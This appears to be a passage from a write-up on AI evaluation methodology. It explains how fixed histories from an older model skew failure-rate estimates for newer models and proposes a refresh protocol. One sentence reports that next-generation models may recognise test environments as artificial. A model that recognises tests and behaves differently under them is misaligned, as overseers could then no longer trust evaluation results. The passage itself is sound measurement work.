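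The score on a fixed set of histories may not keep matching a model's failure rate in its own conversations. Suppose an older model wrote the fixed set, and the last reply is bad in 10% of those histories but in only 3.2% of model A's own. Model A fails 2% of the time after a good reply and 40% of the time after a bad one, so it would fail on 5.8% of the fixed set but on only 3.2% of its own conversations. The gap would be wider for a later model that makes fewer mistakes. However, the set would also lack any new mistakes that the later model tends to repeat, which could make its score too favorable instead.

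Data on how people use models and the tests themselves can also become outdated. WildChat's conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and few of them involve the long tasks with software tools that people now give to models. OpenAI warns that the next generation of models may easily recognize a test environment as artificial, even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation.

At each release, a developer can run the branching protocol on a small sample and compare the failure rates with those from the fixed set. If the rates have diverged, new histories should replace the old ones. Running the same model on the old and new sets before retiring the old set shows how much of a change in the score comes from the histories and how much from the next model.
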